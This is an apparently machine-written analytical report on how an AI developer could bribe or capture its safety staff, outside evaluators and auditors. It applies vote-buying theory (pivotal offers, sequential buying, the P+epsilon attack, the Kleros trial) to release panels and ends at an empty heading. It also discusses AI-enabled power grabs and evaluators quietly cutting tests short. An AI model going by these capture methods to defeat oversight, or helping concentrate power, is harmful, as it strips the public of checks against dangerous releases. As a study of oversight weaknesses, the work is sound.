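# Capture and Bribery of AI Auditors, Evaluators and Safety Staff by a Single Payer

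## Who checks AI developers, and who pays them

Companies that develop advanced AI systems rely on their own safety staff and outside testing organisations to establish whether a system is safe to release. A small number of auditors also check companies' claims about their safety practices against the evidence. This report uses *overseer* to mean anyone whose job is to check an AI developer.

In many cases the developer pays its overseers or supplies something they need for their work, such as access to an unreleased model. The developer, or the person at its head, is then a single *payer* dealing with a group of people, each of whom has some power to obstruct it and wants something from it. These overseers may be the only people who know of a danger before it reaches the public, so it matters whether the payer can win them over and how much it would have to offer.

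### Staff, evaluators and auditors

A developer's safety staff test a model while colleagues are still building it, help write the company's risk assessments, and may have to sign off before a release. How much a refusal counts depends on the company's own rules, which management writes and can change. Staff also see alarming results early, and can take them to the board, a regulator or the press as far as their contracts and the law allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points to a conflict of interest. A developer competing on capability, speed and market position also decides when its own system is too risky to release, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep the launch date.

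Outside evaluators measure what a model can do and how it tends to behave, with most attention to biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and deception. They include non-profits such as METR and Apollo Research and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations together employ only a few hundred people on this work. Evaluators ordinarily cannot forbid a release, but they can report their findings to the developer and, where their contracts permit, publish them. Sometimes reporting to the developer is enough. Developers have fixed problems that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in pre-release tests. Developers and evaluators usually negotiate their contracts one at a time and keep them confidential, so outsiders rarely learn who had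 the final decision on publication. Some developers have used evaluators without naming them.

An audit goes further than a test of a model. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" systems are those within about a year of the best available. Both activities require deep access to unpublished company information, including internal records and interviews with staff. They judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist as of December 2025. The closest work included METR's review of a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage.

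Auditors of this kind would also lack a veto. Their power would come from signing a conclusion or refusing to sign it. The company's board and senior executives would receive the full conclusion, and the public would receive a summary. A refusal would hurt the developer only if someone else, such as an insurer or a government buyer, required a clean audit before doing business with it.

The same proposal sets out four levels of assurance and describes the second-highest as very difficult to reach today. At that level, several accredited auditors would follow a company for years, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. Even then, the scheme assumes that at least one auditor is honest and competent, and collusion among several parties could defeat it. Its protection against bribery therefore depends partly on how much it would cost a payer to compromise every auditor.

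### What reaches them from the developer

Money is the most visible link between AI developers and the people who check them. Developers pay their safety staff salaries, and outside assessors rely on philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an audit at their lowest level of assurance would cost $300,000 to $600,000, one at the next level $1 million or more, and the most demanding ones several million dollars a year. A leading developer could easily afford such a fee, but losing it would matter to an evaluation body with twenty employees.

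Unlike a fee, equity (shares in the company) can rise in value when a release succeeds, so a shareholder has a reason to favour the release even if nobody asks her to. Staff as well as many outside experts own shares in frontier developers, and former employees may find it hard to sell theirs at short notice if the shares do not trade publicly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit, but would let other members of the team disclose theirs and stay on, because a complete ban might leave too few qualified people.

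A developer can also deny an evaluator access to its next model without giving a reason, which leaves the evaluator with much less to evaluate. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access behind twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control these resources never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the study counts the ability to keep working without a provider's consent as part of independence. Most of its cases are also very different from a dispute over a dangerous frontier model, but its distinction between grants and computing credits still applies to one. The study treats a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own for as long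 as it runs, and computing credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's own, because the provider can take them back.

The prospect of future work can also influence auditors. Even when the fee is fixed regardless of the findings, an auditor may suspect that next year's contract depends on a favorable report. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an auditor who loses one as a client cannot easily replace it.

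All of these benefits are *inducements*, meaning anything of value that may sway an overseer, whether or not anyone attaches a condition to it. A *bribe* is an inducement that the payer gives in exchange for a particular decision or for silence. *Capture* is the state in which overseers serve the payer's interest instead of the purpose of the check, and it can happen with or without a bribe. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, who argued that researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure face pressures that compromise their findings even when nobody censors them.

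### What the payer might want

In the simplest case, tests show that a model is dangerous, the head of the company wants to release it anyway, and several people have to approve. The head may also want to bury a finding, which requires everyone who has seen it to keep quiet. The most extreme case is an attempt to use the company's AI to seize political power, which in the past would have required a great many willing participants.

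Several authors expect AI to reduce the number of people whose cooperation is needed to take power illegitimately. Anthropic argues in its published guidance for its Claude models that people who attempted this have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and that when enough of them refused, the attempt became difficult or impossible. If AI systems can do the work, the refusals no longer matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same worry about dictators, who now have to rely on other people but might one day command loyal automated armies and bureaucracies.

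In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted access to their AI company's newest system. Corporate abuse typically involves human intermediaries and leaves a paper trail, but this small group could plan and act through the AI instead. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, extends the point to outsiders, arguing that the "minimum viable coalition" for disrupting a country's politics shrinks once the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model spread to competitors and open models.

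These arguments rest on history and imagined cases, without measurements. They also mostly concern the people who carry out a plan, not those who oversee it. Using AI to write the code or run the operation does not by itself reduce the number of overseers. That number falls only if a company also hands the checking to AI, or does the work where no check applies. This could happen with models that a company uses only internally. Stix and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governance appeared to be absent for such models.

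Where fewer people check AI developers, a single payer can offer each of them more. A fund of $100 million could pay a thousand people $100,000 each, or ten people $10 million each.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the assumption that AI agents will be obedient. It argues that an authoritarian state that relies on them may end up less secure, because they lack the emotions and ethics that move people and no court can meaningfully jail them. This objection seems strongest for a ruler who must trust the machines for decades. An executive who wants one release, or one finding kept quiet, needs much less from them. A developer can also try to train its models to refuse. Anthropic tells Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks. This would restore some of the lost check if the training held, although the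 company that trains the model is also the one that might misuse it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain why the available means of correction fail. Overseers are one of those means, so a payer winning them over would be part of the explanation.

### A panel of five

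Suppose a developer must put each release before a panel of five reviewers: two members of its safety staff, two outside evaluators and an auditor. (Stix and colleagues recommend a somewhat similar body, an oversight board for AI systems in internal use.) The evidence shows that the next model is dangerous. Releasing it would harm each reviewer and people she cares about, and each would pay $1 million to prevent that. The harm comes from the release, so she would bear it even if she voted against. That harm does not include guilt at having approved, which she could avoid by refusing.

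The head of the company wants the release and has money to spend. A reviewer *holds out* by refusing what the head wants and *goes along* by complying.

How many reviewers the head needs depends on the *threshold*, the number of people who must approve for a decision to pass, or refuse for it to be stopped. The head needs three of the five to release the model if a majority decides, but all five if a single objection can stop it.

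The threshold also determines when a reviewer is *pivotal*, meaning that her choice changes the group's decision, given what the others do. Under the majority rule, if four reviewers are split two to two, the fifth is pivotal, and she loses $1 million by approving. If the other four have all approved, the model is released whatever she does, so she loses no money by approving, though it may trouble her conscience. If one objection is enough to stop the release, she is pivotal even after four approvals, because her refusal alone would block the model. So when all five approve, every reviewer is pivotal under the single-objection rule and none is under the majority rule.

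Once a panel has voted, the head knows the result, but anyone who has seen the evidence can still report it to the board, a regulator or a journalist without her colleagues' agreement. That includes people who never sat on the panel, such as the engineer who ran the test. A report stops nothing unless whoever receives it believes it and has the power to act. Even so, a head who has bought three votes still depends on the silence of the two reviewers who lost, and of the three who took the money and may later change their minds. Brundage and colleagues include protected channels and bounties for whistleblowers among the safeguards that the highest levels of assurance would need.

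Much also depends on who can see what each reviewer did. A *hidden choice* is an individual decision that the payer, the reviewer's colleagues or both cannot observe. Secret ballots and anonymous tips create hidden choices. Ordinary testing does too, because a test that finds no dangerous ability can look much the same whether the evaluator pushed hard or stopped early. This leaves the payer unsure whether the evaluator kept her side of a bargain, and her colleagues unsure whether she made one.

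Writers disagree about how much the head of the company would have to spend to win over a panel of reviewers. Some think it could take far less than the reviewers' combined losses, and possibly almost nothing. Others think a larger panel is harder to bribe, since each added member is another person who may refuse or talk. Still others think bribes are largely unnecessary, because ordinary pay, shares and access can sway overseers. Audit reformers want someone other than the developer to choose and pay the auditor.

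## The case that a group is cheap to buy

Bribing three reviewers can cost less than bribing one, under conditions the economist Ernesto Dal Bó described in *Bribing Voters* (2000). With a well-worded offer, a payer can win a majority vote against the wishes of every voter without spending anything, although any of those voters, deciding alone, would have demanded full compensation. Voters in the model are as greedy as a lone official, but they are easier to win over because none of them controls the result.

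### A promise that costs nothing

Dal Bó's example is a property developer who wants three neighbours to sell a green space they share. The example applies directly to a release panel. Suppose a model is released if two of three reviewers approve it, and the release would cost each reviewer $100,000. If one reviewer decided alone, the head of the company would have to offer her more than $100,000.

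Instead the head makes the same promise to each of the three. He will pay a reviewer $101,000 if she approves and exactly one of her two colleagues also approves. In any other case he pays nothing. This is a *pivotal offer*, a promise to pay a large sum only to someone whose vote turns out to be decisive. Counting both the harm and the bribe, each reviewer faces these results:

| Colleagues who approve | If she refuses | If she approves |
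|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 |
| One | $0 | +$1,000 |
| Both | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

Her vote decides the outcome only when exactly one colleague approves, and then the bribe more than covers her loss. Approving is never worse for her than refusing and is sometimes better (it is *weakly dominant*), so she does not need to guess what the others will do.

All three reviewers can reason this way, so all three approve. No single vote is decisive, because the other two approvals are enough. The head therefore keeps his promise without paying anything, and the reviewers together lose $300,000. Without his offer, refusing would have been weakly dominant, because approving would have brought a reviewer nothing and could have cost her $100,000.

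Unanimous refusal is still possible under the offer. If all three reviewers refuse, none can gain by switching alone, because a single approval releases nothing and earns nothing. This makes unanimous refusal an *equilibrium*, an outcome that nobody can improve for herself by changing only her own choice. Dal Bó considers it less likely than unanimous approval, because a reviewer who refuses gives up $1,000 if exactly one colleague approves. Reviewers who trusted one another might still all refuse. The head can rule this out by adding $10 for every approval, whatever the others do. A reviewer then earns more by approving in every row of the table, $10 more when her colleagues vote alike and $1,010 more when they split. All three approve, and he pays $30 in total.

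Some familiar safeguards do little against such an offer. Dal Bó imagines a president who threatens to dismiss regulators for approving bad projects. The threat raises the price of bribing a single regulator to the value of her job, but it adds nothing to the price of bribing a committee, because the payer only has to promise a larger sum that he will never hand over. Enlarging the panel does not help either. If five reviewers decide by majority, the head can make pivotal offers to just four of them. All four approve, so no single vote is decisive and he owes nothing, however the fifth votes. He does not need to know how much each reviewer would lose, provided he can promise more than the largest possible loss.

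### What the payer needs

The reviewers must believe the head's promises, even though he never has to pay. He must also be able to find out the votes, because each reviewer's payment depends on how the others voted. The rule must not require unanimity, or every approval would be decisive and he would owe all three reviewers. In Dal Bó's basic model, reviewers care only about the release and the money. A reviewer who minds having approved, whatever the result, would want to be paid for that too.

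The price depends heavily on the kind of offer the head can make. Suppose he can only offer a flat fee for an approval, perhaps because a more complicated promise would take too long to explain or start an argument. Dal Bó shows that he must spend $200,000 to be sure of the release, $100,000 on each of two reviewers. The third receives nothing and bears her loss. The $200,000 is less than the $300,000 that the three reviewers lose in total, so a release worth $250,000 to the head would go ahead even though it harms the panel more than it benefits him.

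The head can still buy approval for very little even if the reviewers doubt some of his promises. Suppose again that the release is worth $250,000 to him. All three reviewers know all the offers, and they disregard any that could require him to pay more than that in total. The release would cost two of them $100,000 each and the third $1 million. He promises each reviewer $10 for an approval, and promises the first two just over $100,000 each if their approval is decisive. Those two do best by approving, however the others vote. The third can work this out, sees that she cannot stop the release, and takes the $10. Because all three approve, no single approval is decisive, and the head pays $30 in total, with $10 going to each reviewer, including the one with the most to lose.

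Because the head in this example can afford to compensate two reviewers, he does not have to. Dal Bó draws the odd consequence that a payer facing a committee may save money by appearing richer, or keener on the result, than he is. Buyers usually hide how much they want something.

Segal (1999) had studied the same weakness outside voting. *Contracting with Externalities* analyses one buyer or seller who contracts with many people, where each contract changes what the others can expect if they refuse. The payer can exploit this with unequal offers. He offers a few people enough that they will accept whatever the others do, and once they accept, the rest have little to gain by refusing.

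### Buying reviewers one at a time

A payer who cannot use pivotal offers can still approach people in turn. *Sequential Vote Buying* (Chen and Zápal, 2021) studies a leader who offers committee members payment for their votes, one member at a time. Everyone can see who has accepted, and acceptance is binding.

The three reviewers, Ana, Beth and Carla, would each lose $100,000 from the release, which needs two approvals and is worth $250,000 to the head. He goes to Ana first and offers her $1,000, payable on release, for her signed approval. If she refuses, he needs both Beth and Carla, and each could demand $100,000 because he could not replace either of them. He would pay them, since he would still gain $50,000. Ana's refusal would therefore only delay the release slightly, and she would still lose $100,000 but receive no payment.

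In Chen and Zápal's terms, Ana is *dispensable*, and she accepts any payment that makes up for the harm coming sooner. If each round of delay makes the harm 1 percent less bad, her price is $1,000. Once she has signed, the head needs only one more approval. Beth knows that if she refuses, he can buy Carla's approval for $100,000, so she takes $1,000 too. He pays $2,000 in total for the release, and Carla gets nothing.

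If the release were worth only $150,000 to him, this plan would fail. He could not afford both Beth and Carla if Ana refused, so Ana would hold out for her full loss, and promising her that much would leave him unwilling to pay a second reviewer in full. But he could instead pay Ana about $98,000 in cash up front, slightly less than her loss because the harm comes later. Once that money is spent, the release is still worth $150,000 to him, more than the $100,000 it would take to buy either Beth or Carla. Beth then knows she is dispensable and settles for about $1,000, bringing the total to roughly $99,000. If the release were worth less than $100,000 to him, neither method would work. The payer's stake therefore matters here in a way that it does not with fully credible pivotal offers.

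Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Contracts and Externalities*, had earlier found a similar two-stage pattern, in which the payer offers good terms to a first group of people and then makes much lower offers to the rest, one by one. They also allowed the payer to return to anyone who had refused. In some equilibria the group could then delay him for a long time, but not forever.

An older version of the argument comes from competition law. A dominant supplier may pay customers to sign exclusive contracts, leaving rivals with too few customers to survive. Customers as a whole lose, but each may sign for much less than her loss if she expects others to sign. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley developed this argument in 1991, and Segal and Whinston extended it in 2000. *Competing for Loyalty* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2015) explains that the supplier succeeds by turning customers against one another, either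 through unequal offers or by approaching them in sequence. An AI developer could in principle treat outside evaluators the same way, offering access and paid work to those who let it decide what they publish. An evaluator who refused after most others had signed would lose the work and might do little to keep the public informed.

Iaryczower and Oliveros also asked what happens when two payers compete for the same group. When the payers' success harms the members, competition generally leaves the members better off. So overseers might be cheap partly because nobody is bidding against the developer.

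Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, applied the exclusive-contract model to politicians. They compare an autocrat, who would lose 50 if he granted a favour, with five legislators, who would lose 10 each. The autocrat will not sell for less than 50. Each legislator loses 5 if she votes for the favour and it fails, so a lobbyist who gains 80 could easily pay 5 to each of the three whose votes he needs. The legislators know this, so they all expect the favour to pass, and all five vote for it in return for almost nothing.

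Rasmusen and Ramseyer wanted to explain why real bribes are often so small. One of their cases is the New York congressman Mario Biaggi, who used his influence to save a large Brooklyn dockyard from bankruptcy and received three Florida holidays worth $3,000. Such cases fit the theory but do not test it. They also list other explanations, including competition among politicians to sell the same favour and the risk that a later legislature will take it back.

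### A test on anonymous jurors

The closest thing to a direct test comes from cryptocurrency. Some online systems ask scattered, anonymous jurors whether a claim is true and reward those who vote with the majority. The designers hope that jurors will vote honestly because each expects the others to do so. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a way to overturn such a system at no cost, an idea he credited to Andrew Miller.

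Suppose jurors earn $100 for voting with the majority, and an attacker wants them to declare a false claim true. He promises $101 to everyone who votes "true" if the majority votes "false", and nothing if the majority votes "true". A juror who expects an honest majority gets $100 for joining it and $101 for voting with the attacker. If she expects the attacker to win, she gets nothing for an honest vote and $100 for a dishonest one. Voting "true" pays better in both cases, so every self-interested juror does it. The attacker wins and owes nothing. (In Buterin's notation the reward is P and the extra dollar is epsilon, a very small amount.)

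Buterin's attacker promises to compensate people for being on the losing side, and Dal Bó's payer promises to compensate them for being decisive, but in both cases the promise itself prevents the situation in which the money would be due. Buterin suggested making jurors put down a large deposit that they could lose by voting with the minority. This would not stop the attack, but the attacker would have to show that he could pay more than the deposits. Buterin also noted that Bitcoin had survived despite a similar weakness, possibly because enough of its participants were not purely self-interested.

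In 2018 Kleros, an online arbitration service, ran a public trial on Ethereum. Users submitted pictures for a list of "doges", a dog meme, and jurors ruled on the disputed ones. According to LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge*, anyone who got a cat onto the list could claim 2 ether, Ethereum's currency, and later 50. One user offered jurors 0.3 ether each to let a cat through. He told CoinDesk (2018) that he gave up because the bribes would have cost more than the prize.

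Other attackers used Buterin's method. They put their offers into smart contracts, programs that pay automatically once certain conditions are met, so jurors did not have to trust the attacker. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* counted 33 votes for the attackers out of the 163 cast in rounds where the contract guaranteed the bribe, or about a fifth, though in theory nearly everyone should have accepted. In the largest of these rounds, 24 of 122 votes went to the attackers. One cat got through two bribed rounds, but a community member appealed, and the next jury, which was offered no bribe, rejected it by 14 votes to none.

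Kleros suggested several reasons why so many jurors refused. Many had joined because they liked the project and wanted it to succeed. Others may not have understood the offer, or may have suspected a trap in the attacker's code. Several said the bribes were too small. Ten jurors voted more than once in disputes with such an offer, and only two of them voted sometimes for the attacker's side and sometimes against it. Most therefore seem to have had a settled attitude to bribes instead of weighing each offer.

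This is good evidence that people do not automatically follow a weakly dominant strategy when offered one. It is weaker evidence about large bribes, because the question was whether a picture showed a dog, the trial's jurors used only 49 distinct addresses, and Kleros was reporting on the safety of its own product. Still, AI safety staff may resemble these jurors in that many presumably chose the job because they cared about its purpose.

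### Promises that no court will enforce

The most direct objection is that a bribe is not an enforceable contract. Once a decisive reviewer has approved, the head can save $101,000 by breaking his promise to pay her. If she foresees this, she expects to lose $100,000 in the one case where her vote matters, so refusing becomes the better choice again. The Kleros trial gives the objection some support. Attackers there also wrote promises into the pictures they submitted, with no contract to enforce them, and won few votes.

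Dal Bó replies that a payer who expects to face many committees over the years has a reason to protect a reputation for keeping promises. This fits AI developers fairly well, because they release one model after another and often deal with the same staff and evaluators. If a developer broke its promise to one reviewer, the next panel could be much more expensive to bribe.

The difficulty with this reply is that a pivotal offer that works never leads to a payment, so the payer builds no record of paying. Because bribes are secret, one reviewer also can't easily learn how the payer treated another. The payer would have to rely on a reputation earned elsewhere, for instance by always paying promised bonuses. Even a long relationship does not guarantee honesty. Halac studied agreements that depend on the value of future dealings when only one side knows how good its alternatives are. An employer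 with good alternatives may pretend to need the relationship more than he does, so that workers believe his promises, and then refuse to pay.

Technology could remove the need for trust between briber and bribed in some settings. Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025) examine automatic contracts for bribing people who validate cryptocurrency transactions. These contracts can work without trust because a digital signature often proves that the validator did what the briber asked. Overseers of AI rarely leave such proof. For example, a signature cannot show that an evaluator deliberately stopped a test too early.

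Paying cash up front is a simpler way around the objection. In Chen and Zápal's second version, the head pays Ana before the vote, so she does not need to trust him to pay later. Beth only has to believe that he still wants the release and can afford to buy Carla's approval. She can believe this without a promise from him because buying that approval is in his own interest.

The head must then trust Ana instead. If he is buying an approval, she can sign it as she takes the money. Silence is harder to buy this way, because she could accept the cash today and go to a journalist next year. To keep her quiet, he needs benefits that continue only while she says nothing, such as a salary, shares she has not yet received, or another evaluation contract. All these are legal to give, and he may never have to mention the condition.

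## The case that numbers protect a group

A larger panel costs more to bribe if the payer can reward each reviewer only for her own vote, though the difference is smaller than common sense suggests. In Dal Bó's model, the payer avoids this extra cost by promising money that depends on how the whole panel votes.

Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, model a payer who makes public offers and wants to be certain of winning. He does not know how much each member would lose from the decision, and the members do not know this about one another. They assume that when a set of offers could lead to several equilibria, the members play the one that is worst for the payer. This rules out the case where everyone sells for almost nothing because everyone expects the others to sell.

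### Paying for a vote that may not count

Suppose two of three reviewers must approve a release that would cost each of them somewhere between nothing and $1 million, with every amount equally likely. A reviewer who approves gets her bribe whether or not the release goes ahead, but her vote changes the outcome only if the other two split. She therefore accepts if the bribe is larger than her loss multiplied by the chance of a split. A reviewer who would lose $600,000 and thinks the chance of a split is one in three accepts any bribe above $200,000.

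If the head of the company bribes only two reviewers, the third refuses, and each bribed reviewer's vote decides the outcome whenever the other approves. To be certain of both votes, he has to offer enough to persuade a reviewer who would lose the full $1 million and is sure that her colleague will approve, which means $1 million each, or $2 million in total.

Bribing all three is cheaper. For any given bribe, reviewers with losses below some cutoff *c*, in millions of dollars, accept and the others refuse. Because losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *c* is also the chance that any one colleague approves. A reviewer is pivotal when exactly one of her two colleagues approves, which has a probability of 2*c*(1 − *c*). A reviewer whose loss is exactly *c* is indifferent, so the bribe must equal her loss times the chance that she is pivotal, or *c* × 2*c*(1 − *c*).

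That expression has a maximum of 8/27, at *c* = 2/3. If the head offers each reviewer slightly more than 8/27 of a million dollars, about $296,000, no cutoff is stable. A reviewer at any cutoff would prefer to accept, and so would one with slightly more to lose, so the cutoff rises until all three accept. The bribes total about $889,000, or 8/9 of a million.

The third bribe saves the payer more than it costs because it makes the other two reviewers less likely to be pivotal. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the cheapest plan always involves bribing at least about 1.5 times as many people as the threshold, or the whole panel if the panel is smaller. A payer who needs eight approvals would bribe at least eleven people. The payer bribes more people when the members' losses vary more, and bribes everyone when the losses are evenly spread.

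For evenly spread losses, the total price equals the threshold multiplied by the probability that exactly that many members approve, if each member approves with a probability equal to the threshold divided by the size of the panel. The table applies this formula to several panels, in millions of dollars. Louis-Sidois and Musolff give the 0.89 figure, and the other majority prices are calculated from their formula.

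| Reviewers | Approvals needed for a majority | Total price under majority rule | Price per reviewer | Total price if one objection stops the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.04 | 0.21 | 5 |
| 101 | 51 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 101 |

Under majority rule, three reviewers are slightly cheaper to buy than one, and five cost barely more than one. Beyond that, the total rises roughly with the square root of the panel's size, so a panel must be about four times as large to cost twice as much. The 101 reviewers would together lose about $50 million on average, but the head can buy them for $4 million. Adding reviewers without raising the threshold makes the panel cheaper to buy. With five reviewers and a threshold still at two approvals, the price falls to $0.69 million.

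Much of this discount exists because reviewers do not know how strongly their colleagues object. Suppose instead that everyone knows each reviewer would lose exactly $500,000. One of three reviewers can then take a small bribe while the other two refuse it, because each of those two knows that her refusal is decisive. The head has to pay the full $500,000 to as many reviewers as he needs, or $1 million for a panel of three and $25.5 million for a panel of 101. Reviewers who have discussed the evidence, and know that their colleagues also take the danger seriously, may cost much more to bribe than the table shows.

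If reviewers vote one after another in public, the early voters tend to take the money and rely on later ones to refuse. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that this makes a small panel more expensive to buy and a large one cheaper. By their formula, five reviewers voting in turn would cost $1.67 million instead of $1.04 million, but no majority-rule panel voting this way would cost more than $2 million, however large.

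All these prices assume that the head pays people who approve. He could instead threaten those who refuse, for example with dismissal or the loss of a contract. Louis-Sidois and Musolff point out that if the threat works, everyone approves and he spends nothing. He only needs enough resources to make the threat believable.

### When one objection is enough

But if a single objection can stop the release, each reviewer's vote decides the outcome once the others approve, so she has no reason to accept less than her full loss. The head doesn't know what that loss is, so he must offer every reviewer the maximum of $1 million to be certain of the release. The total is $3 million for three reviewers and $101 million for 101. Louis-Sidois and Musolff conclude that only a unanimity requirement protects a committee in this way, because the payer can no longer exploit members' doubts about whether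 their votes count.

A single-objection rule also lets one reviewer who cannot be bought at any price block approval, while under majority rule the others can outvote that reviewer. If each reviewer independently has a 10 percent chance of being such a person, a panel of five has a 41 percent chance of including at least one.

The protection is fragile, however. If the rule changes to require two objections to stop a release, then by the same formula, bribing a panel of five costs $1.64 million instead of $5 million, and bribing a panel of 101 costs about $37 million instead of $101 million. A company might well want this change because reviewers make mistakes. If each of five reviewers has a 5 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model, and their errors are independent, a single-objection rule blocks 23 percent of safe models. Requiring two objections reduces that to about 2 percent.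 With 101 reviewers and a single-objection rule, hardly any safe models would be released.

Requiring unanimity can also cause the opposite mistake. Louis-Sidois and Musolff cite work by Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showing that unanimity makes a group's information harder to combine. A reviewer with mild doubts knows that her vote matters only if everyone else has approved. She may infer that her colleagues saw nothing wrong, and approve despite her doubts. If all the reviewers reason this way, a dangerous model could pass even though several had noticed a problem.

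Requiring every reviewer's approval makes a release expensive to buy, but it also lets someone who wants to block a harmless release, such as a competitor, do so cheaply by buying a single objection. If reviewers would each lose between nothing and $1 million from the delay, the formula gives a price of about $410,000 for a panel of five, compared with $1 million for a lone decision-maker. A reviewer who opposes every release on principle, or has a grudge against the company, can block it without being bribed.

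In *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of their study, Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019) present the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa's jury tampering in 1962 as an example of a payer buying more votes than he needs. A former associate later testified that Hoffa had tried to reach as many jurors as possible, that a promise to help with a promotion was enough for one of them, and that he kept making offers after another juror reported him. But an American federal jury has to be unanimous to convict, so Hoffa could escape conviction by winning over a single juror. The case illustrates at least as well how unanimity helps a payer who wants to prevent a decision.

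Some compromises keep part of the protection. If one member of a five-person panel is known to be incorruptible, Dal Bó's reasoning implies that requiring four approvals is enough. The head then needs approval from all four of the others, so each is pivotal and demands a bribe that covers her full loss. Under this rule, one mistaken objection would no longer stop a safe model. However, it is hard to know that a panel has an incorruptible member.

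Dal Bó also considers letting the members vote in secret, after hearing the payer's offers, on whether to require unanimity for this decision. Suppose each of five reviewers would lose $1 million. If any one of them can impose unanimity, the head has to compensate all five, at a cost of $5 million. If three must agree to the change, he can prevent it by buying three reviewers for about $3 million. If all five must agree, he needs to buy only one, for $1 million. The vote on the rule has to be secret, or he could buy it as cheaply as the vote on the release.

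Dal Bó doubts that any real committee could let one member impose unanimity, because that member could demand it for a project she disliked and then vote the project down. He suggests that legislatures do something milder when they send a controversial bill through several committees, each of which can stop it. An AI developer could require unanimity only for models with a particular dangerous ability and decide ordinary releases by majority. The head of the company would then have a reason to interfere with the earlier judgement about which models count as dangerous.

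### Conscience and contracts

Reviewers may also mind having voted to approve something dangerous, whatever the group decides. Dal Bó treats this as a separate personal harm from voting the wrong way, which could be guilt or damage to a member's career if others find out.

A personal cost is harder for the payer to avoid because a reviewer bears it whether or not her vote is pivotal. Suppose three reviewers would each lose $100,000 from the release and bear a personal cost of $20,000 for approving it. The head can still cover the $100,000 with a pivotal offer that he will never have to pay. But he must pay each reviewer slightly more than $20,000 for her approval, whatever the others do, so he spends just over $60,000 on a panel he could otherwise have had for nothing. If the personal cost were more than twice the loss from the release, he would do better to buy just two reviewers and compensate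 each for both the loss and the personal cost.

The same reasoning applies to the 101 reviewers in the table who cost only $40,000 each to bribe. If each also had a personal cost of $100,000, her price would rise to $140,000, because her small chance of being pivotal reduces only the part of the price that comes from the release. Among the protections that do not require unanimity, personal cost probably grows most reliably with numbers, since each extra person the head has to bribe has her own conscience or reputation.

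The personal cost of supporting a bad project depends on what the people around a group member think. An auditor who signs a public conclusion risks her reputation and perhaps her licence, while a member of the safety staff whose approval stays inside the company risks less. Dal Bó notes that the cost can even be negative, if the people who judge a member are misinformed and reward her for supporting a bad project. This could happen in a company where colleagues admire whoever helps to ship a model and see objectors as obstructive.

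Reviewers could also protect themselves by signing a contract, before the head makes any offer, that requires anyone who approves a dangerous model to pay a large penalty to those who refuse. Dal Bó shows that such a contract could raise the price of capture as high as the reviewers liked. They would need enough money to pay the penalties and a way to enforce them, which most committees lack. He argues that political parties partly fill this gap in legislatures because they can discipline members who break a deal. A professional body that could expel auditors might do something similar.

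Such a contract protects the members more reliably than it protects the public. In Dal Bó's analysis, members who can bargain as a group may sell the decision for exactly what it is worth to the payer. Five reviewers who stand to lose a total of $5 million would gain by accepting $20 million, even if the release harmed millions of other people. They would refuse only if they also cared about those people or had agreed to a penalty they could not later cancel.

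### A rival with money

Someone else may be willing to pay for the opposite decision. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two buyers who make offers in turn, where the losing side always gets a last chance to win votes back. It shows that the first buyer may then spend less by bribing more people than he needs.

Suppose five reviewers do not care about the release, three approvals are enough, and a rival will spend up to $1 million to stop it. If the head bribes exactly three reviewers, the rival only has to win back one, so each must receive at least $1 million. If he bribes all five, the rival must win back three, so each needs only about $333,000. Bribing all five therefore costs about $1.67 million instead of $3 million, but without a rival he could have bribed these indifferent reviewers for almost nothing. *Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider,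 2019) reports a laboratory test of the theory in which buyers assembled larger majorities than they needed.

A rival does not always raise the price, though. *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008) models two sides that can keep outbidding each other, and compares two ways of paying. In the first, each side pays for votes up front and gets no refund if it loses. Suppose the release is worth $5 million to the head, and stopping it is worth $3 million to a rival. The rival can see that it would be outbid and would lose whatever it had paid for votes, so it does not bid, and the head wins for next to nothing.

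In the second, each side makes promises it must keep only if it wins. A losing bid costs nothing, so the rival keeps bidding up to $3 million. The head has to match that sum and also overcome the reviewers' own objections. The money goes to the reviewers closest to undecided, since they are the cheapest to win over. Dekel and colleagues assume throughout that no voter thinks her own vote will decide the result, which fits a large electorate better than a panel of five.

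This comparison suggests that anyone competing with a developer for the loyalty of its overseers should pay for results. A foundation or an insurer could promise a reward to staff whose evidence stops a dangerous release, and would owe nothing if the release went ahead. Such a reward could also tempt people to raise false alarms, especially where one objection is enough to stop a release.

### More people who might talk

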